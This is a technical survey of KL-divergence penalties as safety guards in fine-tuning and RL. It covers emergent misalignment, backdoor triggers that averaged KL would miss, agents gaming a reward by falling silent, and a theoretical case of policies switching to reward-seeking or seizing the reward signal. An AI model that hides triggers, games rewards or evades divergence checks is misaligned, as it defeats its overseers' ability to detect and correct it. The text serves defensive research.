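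All the old abilities in these tests are general skills, so the curve provides little evidence about refusals. In the earlier Qwen2.5-7B run on benign examples, the model lost most of its refusals while its MMLU score barely fell. A single curve cannot predict both losses from the KL on the new task's prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain the mechanism and do not know whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

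### KL penalties as a guard during fine-tuning

A fine-tuning service could add a KL penalty to every customer's training run, partly to guard against *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code without disclosing it, and the models then answered unrelated questions harmfully, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

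Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice, with about 5,400 examples of each. They added to the loss 0.1 times the KL divergence between the model being trained and the original, computed on the fine-tuning examples rather than on unrelated prompts. With LoRA, this needs no second copy of the model, because turning off the adapter recovers the original.

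A useful guard should prevent broad misbehaviour while still letting the model learn the task in its training data. Here that task is giving bad advice, but a legitimate customer's task might be just as unusual. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o mini judged misaligned, first on general questions and then on questions within the training domain.

| Training data | No defence | KL on training data | Original model's answers mixed in | Selected safety data mixed in |
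|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.7 / 54.1 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.3 / 22.5 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 4.9 / 52.2 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 0.6 / 17.7 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The KL penalty removed at least 90 percent of the general misalignment on every dataset, and also 31 to 62 percent of the behaviour that the training data taught. Models trained with the penalty gave the fewest incoherent answers of those in the table, at most 2.3 percent on general questions, compared with 11 to 23 percent without a defence. Each figure comes from a single training run.

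The two methods on the right add 5 percent of extra training data and cost the narrow task almost nothing. In one of them, the original model answers harmless prompts from a general dataset, and the researchers mix these answers into training. This amounts to a KL penalty on unrelated prompts, because

−E_{y ∼ π_ref}[ log π_θ(y | x) ] = KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) + the entropy of π_ref,

and the entropy does not depend on the model in training. Its protection ranged from 75 to 98 percent, less even than that of the penalty on the training data. The other method selects examples that misaligned models find much less likely than the aligned model does, and it did best on three of the four datasets.

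The penalty on training data had mixed results on benign tasks. In an algebra task that swapped the meanings of symbols such as + and ×, the model scored between 30 and 38 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and at most 1 percent with the penalty. On questions in Faroese, a language few models have learned, the penalty raised the score from 41.6 to 44.6 percent. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 66.3 to 90.7 percent without a penalty and to 87.7 percent with one.

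The failure on algebra is larger than expected from a KL weight of 0.1. If the original model gives the target a probability of 0.001 in a two-way choice, the best policy under a reverse KL penalty with that weight still gives it 0.97. The original model may be far more confident than that in the usual meaning of the symbols. Or the software may sum the KL over tokens but average the ordinary loss, which would make the effective weight grow with the length of the answer.

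In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice while penalizing KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) on about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. They compared seven methods, and this simple penalty gave a better trade-off than more elaborate ones, such as projecting the training gradient away from the gradient on the safety examples. Mixing the same examples into training did not prevent misalignment. The researchers think this is because the example answers came from another source, so mixing teaches the model their wording, while the penalty keeps it close to its original distribution. No method removed the trade-off entirely.

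The protection depends on which prompts are used. In a second experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on greatest-common-divisor problems in which users proposed only correct answers. The model became more likely to agree with incorrect answers, both on divisor problems and on other subjects. On the divisor problems, safety examples about divisors prevented this, but examples about capital cities did not. Results varied widely between runs.

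When to apply the penalty is also unsettled. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) starts with a strong KL penalty and lets it decay, to stop a model from picking up another model's traits through training data that do not mention them. In the refusal experiments of Qi and colleagues, most of the damage from benign fine-tuning came in the first ten updates, which supports protecting the model early. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment appears late, after the model has nearly finished learning the task. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a little training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread. A penalty that has decayed by the end of training might therefore be gone when emergent misalignment appears.

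Schreiber and Goldstein also question how often such a guard is necessary. Only 2 of 12 open models showed consistent emergent misalignment. After medical fine-tuning, stopping early avoided the spread of untruthful answers in 67 percent of cases. Differences in training data probably explain part of the disagreement with other studies. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 4 percent misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 20 to 26 percent after training on the three kinds of bad advice. A fair test of a KL penalty would compare it with early stopping at the same level of task performance.

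Standard evaluations may also overstate the protection. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after some common remedies, such as later fine-tuning on benign data, models behave well on ordinary questions but misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the original training data. The general test of Kaczér and colleagues has eight questions in three formats each, so it can include few such cues.

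## What a small divergence does and does not guarantee

A developer who reads a KL figure usually wants to know whether a model that almost never wrote dangerous instructions before fine-tuning will still almost never write them afterwards. The KL limits how much more often the model can write them, but this limit is weak for rare events.

### From a divergence to the probability of an event

Let A be any set of responses to a prompt, such as all those containing working instructions for a weapon. Let p be the probability that π_ref writes a response in A, and q the probability that π_θ does. For a response in A, the log-ratio of the two policies is ln(q/p) plus the log-ratio of their probabilities within A. Splitting the sum that defines the sequence KL into responses inside and outside A therefore gives

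KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q KL_in + (1 − q) KL_out.

KL_in is the divergence between the two policies' relative probabilities among responses in A, and KL_out is the same for all other responses. Neither can be negative, so

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*. Reducing each response to a yes or no on whether A happens cannot increase the divergence. The right side is the binary KL, which is the KL between two yes-or-no distributions. A policy reaches this minimum if it changes only the probability of A and keeps the relative probabilities of responses within A, and of those outside A, the same.

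For an event with a reference probability of one in a million, the minimum costs are:

| New probability q | KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) | KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 13.8 | infinite |

A policy can make the event 10,000 times as likely with a reverse KL of only 0.08 nats over a whole response, less than the reverse KL at a single token in the three-token example. The forward KL, which is less sensitive to new behaviour, is even smaller.

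To turn a KL limit into a limit on q, one looks for the largest q whose binary KL stays within it. There is no simple formula, but the binary KL rises steadily as q moves above p, so a binary search finds the answer. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends the same search for the version with the arguments reversed. Many papers instead use Pinsker's inequality, |q − p| ≤ √(KL/2), which holds for either direction and needs no search. For p = one in a million it gives much weaker limits:

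| Limit on KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) | Largest q by data processing | Largest q by Pinsker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 71% |
| 10 | 76% | no limit |

Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound once the KL exceeds 2 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, |q − p| ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), always gives a bound below 1. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) presents it alongside an improved version. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), the Bretagnolle–Huber bound becomes tighter than Pinsker's at about 1.6 nats. At 10 nats, it still allows q to reach 99.998 percent.

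A more useful shortcut appears in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (2026). Dropping one non-negative term from the binary KL and bounding another by ln 2 gives KL ≥ q ln(1/p) − ln 2, and so

q ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

At 10 nats this gives 77 percent, close to the exact 76. An event's rarity under the reference protects so little because p enters only through its logarithm. To guarantee that q stays below 1 percent under a limit of 1 nat, p would have to be below about 10⁻⁴⁶.

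### What an average over prompts hides

These bounds apply to one prompt at a time, but developers usually report the mean KL over many prompts. *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (2025) states the chain rule for KL for any pair of variables. By that rule, the mean equals the KL between the two policies' joint distributions of prompts and responses, provided both policies receive the same prompts. The mean therefore limits how often an event happens across all prompts together, but gives little information about any single prompt.

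If fine-tuning adds 20 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and changes nothing else, the mean KL divergence across prompts rises by only 0.002 nats. But 20 nats is enough for the policy to always give a response that the reference would give about twice in a billion attempts. A random test set of 1,000 prompts would miss every affected prompt about 90 percent of the time, and the measured KL would then be exactly zero. A hidden trigger phrase that unlocks harmful answers would produce this pattern.

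### Distance is not harm

A policy with zero KL divergence from its reference has all of the reference's faults, and a strong penalty for diverging from that reference makes those faults harder to correct.

A large KL may also be harmless. Suppose training teaches a model to open every answer with a greeting that the reference would use once in 10,000 responses. This adds 9.2 nats per response to the KL, all of it in KL_in and KL_out if the greeting has no bearing on whether an answer is dangerous. Another model with a KL of 9.2 nats could write the one-in-a-million response 71 percent of the time.

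*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with a fine-tuning method meant to make an agent's failures easier to forecast. The first token of the model's replies diverged from the base model by an average of 1.35 nats under the forecasting method and 2.44 nats under supervised fine-tuning. The models at 1.35 nats answered 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, and the base model answered 15. The models at 2.44 nats answered 0 to 9 normally, most often failing because they stopped after their reasoning without giving a reply. The larger divergence came with worse damage, but this test detected none at a first-token divergence of 1.35 nats.

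*Watch the Weights* (2025) reports a case in which harmful behavior had a smaller KL divergence from benign behavior than refusals did. The study examined a model with a planted trigger that made it comply with harmful requests, and compared the model's first-token distributions on different kinds of prompt. The distribution for harmful prompts was much closer to the one for benign prompts when the trigger was present. The model usually began its refusals with "Sorry", but often began its replies to both benign and triggered harmful prompts with "Sure".

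### When the reference imitates someone trusted

So far p has been the reference's own probability for the event. But a base model usually imitates people, and those people may be safer than the model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit towards an imitator can fail for this reason.

The argument starts from the fact that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted policy never takes a certain action, and a model trained to imitate it takes that action once in 1,000 times. KL(trusted ‖ imitator), the direction that imitation training minimizes, is then only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has a KL of zero from the imitator but an infinite KL from the trusted policy. A policy with a KL of 2.76 nats from the imitator could take the action half the time.

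Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that gives every computable policy a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its program length in bits, then updates these weights on a record of trusted human actions. For any event that has not yet happened, each program that imitates the humans has a slightly longer variant that behaves identically until the event occurs and then pursues the reward as well as it can. Past data cannot distinguish the two, so if the extra code takes Δ bits, the imitator must keep at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of its weight on the variants. Once the event happens, a policy can therefore switch to near-optimal reward-seeking with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats (the published theorem has a looser constant).

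At 100 bits, the bound would be 69 nats for the rest of the agent's existence, however long it acts. The nearly unpenalized runs of Bai and colleagues reached divergences in this range in a single response. More human data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number falls extraordinarily slowly.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but it does not show that training will find it. Calling the policy dangerous also assumes that near-maximal reward is unacceptable, for instance because the surest way to achieve it is to take control of the reward signal. Language models are also not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in practice.

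In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student. The base version of the language model Mixtral-8x7B generated the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers found a constant KL penalty hard to tune, so they built a policy network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode. The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5. The agents used most of their budget on the first few silences, after which the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so more empty turns added almost nothing to the divergence.

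A language model judge preferred the base model's transcripts to those of the 20-nat agents 89 percent of the time and to those of the 10-nat agents 85 percent of the time. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, KL per token fell, but empty turns stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. They advise developers to watch the total KL of a response rather than its average per token.

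They also argue that the agents must be further from the human data than from the base model. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a 10-nat budget should allow only behaviour that appears in at least one training conversation in 22,000, and they doubt that silent teachers are that common. That threshold is right for a policy that always falls silent, but the 10-nat agents did so only some of the time. If a policy falls silent in half of its episodes, the data-processing bound allows a reference probability as low as five in ten billion. The conclusion may still be true, but only if silent teachers are much rarer than the researchers suggest. They also acknowledge that silence is bad teaching but not a catastrophe, and that the experiment does not test the link between simplicity and optimality, because silence is simple for reasons other than its high reward.

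In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader argued that if a situation is familiar enough for past rewards to be a guide, it should also be familiar enough to predict normal behaviour, so imitation is no more limited than reinforcement learning. Another answered that rewards generalize further than behaviour, since people can recognize a cure for malaria even if it involves steps that nobody would have taken. A third compared the silent agents to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier, and suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of a response as well as to its tokens.

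A participant in the discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* argued that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and hardly restrains plans, so a model can write beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat. The arithmetic supports this. If the reference would choose a plan once in 1,000 times, a model that always chooses it adds 6.9 nats to the divergence, and carrying out the plan in fluent prose may add nothing more.

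Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of models that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models assign an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.01 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The imitator's action probabilities sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks a human for help. As long as the set includes the true model of the trusted policy, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is therefore within b nats of the trusted policy.

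Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to substitute a small ensemble of models where catastrophe is possible. They also expect the method to limit superhuman ability, and it needs people available to answer.

### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

Small changes in an agent's actions can add up over many steps to a very different outcome. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, illustrate this with a simulated insulin controller. If a policy gives slightly less insulin at each step, its actions stay close to those of its reference policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

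They propose penalizing the difference between the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which are the distributions of states and actions that each policy visits over time, with later steps counting for less. They also replace KL with the χ² divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily. If an event has probability p under the reference policy and q under the new one, χ² is at least (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1 percent therefore requires a χ² divergence of at least about 100, but a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats.

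Their guarantee assumes that the proxy reward has a correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference visits. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference, and let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) ( g − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

The difference between the standardized proxy and r times the standardized true reward has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference times √χ², which proves the result. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 at χ² = 4 guarantees a true gain of at least 1, but a proxy gain of 2.5 at χ² = 25 does not guarantee any true gain, because the lower bound is −0.63.

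The bound applies only if the policy never visits anything the reference never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any r, there are problems where a policy could improve both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

The experiments tested the penalties in four simulations and in RLHF, with five training runs per setting. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty weight, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

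| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL over actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² over actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL over states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² over states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Reference policy itself | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

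For glucose, nearly all the gain comes from including states in the penalty, and χ² adds much only in the gridworld. RLHF has no separate entries for penalties that include states because a chatbot's single response is one action, which makes them the same as penalties on actions alone. In RLHF, χ² leads KL by 0.13, but the KL result had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. This is weak evidence for changing the penalty on ordinary chat models.

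Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on the divergence between action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. One reason is that these penalties use a discounted average over steps. By the data-processing inequality, the total KL over all steps limits how far the probability of any outcome can move from its value under the reference policy. But an average of 0.01 nats over 1,000 steps is a total of 10 nats, which is a very loose limit.

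Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reply that this guarantee is weak. They train the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation, which gives

true gain ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²).

In the example with g = 2 and χ² = 4, this guarantees 1.6 instead of 1. However, both bounds are positive exactly when g² exceeds (1 − r²)χ², so they guarantee improvement for the same policies and differ only in how much they guarantee.

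Liu and colleagues' practical criticism is more damaging. Laidlaw and colleagues could not calculate χ² over visited states directly, so they trained a second network, a discriminator, to estimate it. Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator had been trained too little and that policies still visited states the reference never reached. Training it longer reduced these visits and improved worst-case reward. Their own method had the best worst-case reward, which is the quantity it maximizes, but they claim only that it is competitive on the true reward. They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose their settings using the true reward, which a developer would not have.

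### Limits that protect rare events

A developer can measure a specific danger directly by sampling responses. If 300 sampled responses to a harmful prompt contain no harmful answer, the probability of one is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. A test of this size would usually catch a rise from one in a million to 1 percent, which can add as little as 0.08 nats to the KL. Sampling works only for dangers and prompts that the developer thought to test.

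Training can also impose such limits on each prompt. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) minimizes the KL from a helpful but unsafe reference, while requiring the probability of a refusal to stay above one threshold on every unsafe training prompt and below another on every safe one. Each training example has its own penalty weight, which grows while its limit is violated, and a further term relaxes limits that conflict too strongly with the task. Across three tasks with small models, the paper reports fewer severe violations than when limits apply to averages, with performance largely unchanged. The limits apply only to training prompts, so the model can still violate them on new ones.

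In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use a safe reference policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. They calibrate on data from the safe policy to keep the risk within a tolerance the user sets, and prove that this works with a finite sample. The guarantee covers only the loss the user defines, not harms that the loss ignores.

Another option is to control the divergence while the model writes, which also covers untested prompts. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) analyses a policy that switches between two models. It uses the first model wherever that model's token KL from the second is at most ε, and the second model everywhere else. The policy's sequence KL from the second model is then at most ε times the expected number of tokens from the first. If the second model is aligned and ε is 0.001, the sequence KL for a 500-token response is at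 most 0.5 nats on every prompt. Within that bound, an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the aligned model could still have a 5 percent probability under the policy.

Stronger protection for rare events requires a different divergence. *The aBc Problem and Equator Sampling Renyi Divergences* (2019) states the data-processing inequality for the whole family of *Rényi divergences*, which includes KL as order 1. Order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio π_θ/π_ref for any response. For an order α above 1, the inequality gives

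q ≤ (p e^D)^((α−1)/α),

where D is the Rényi divergence of π_θ from π_ref. Under a limit of 1 nat, a one-in-a-million event can reach 9.5 percent with KL, 0.16 percent with order 2 and 0.0003 percent with infinite order.

Best-of-n sampling limits rare events more tightly than its KL alone implies. Best-of-16 has a KL of up to 1.84 nats, and another policy with that KL could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 17 percent. But best-of-16 never makes any response more than 16 times as likely as the reference does, so the event stays below 16 in a million whatever the reward model scores highly. The same cap applies to good responses, so a correct proof that the reference writes once in a million attempts would still be rare after best-of-16, while a policy trained under an ordinary KL penalty could learn to write it regularly.
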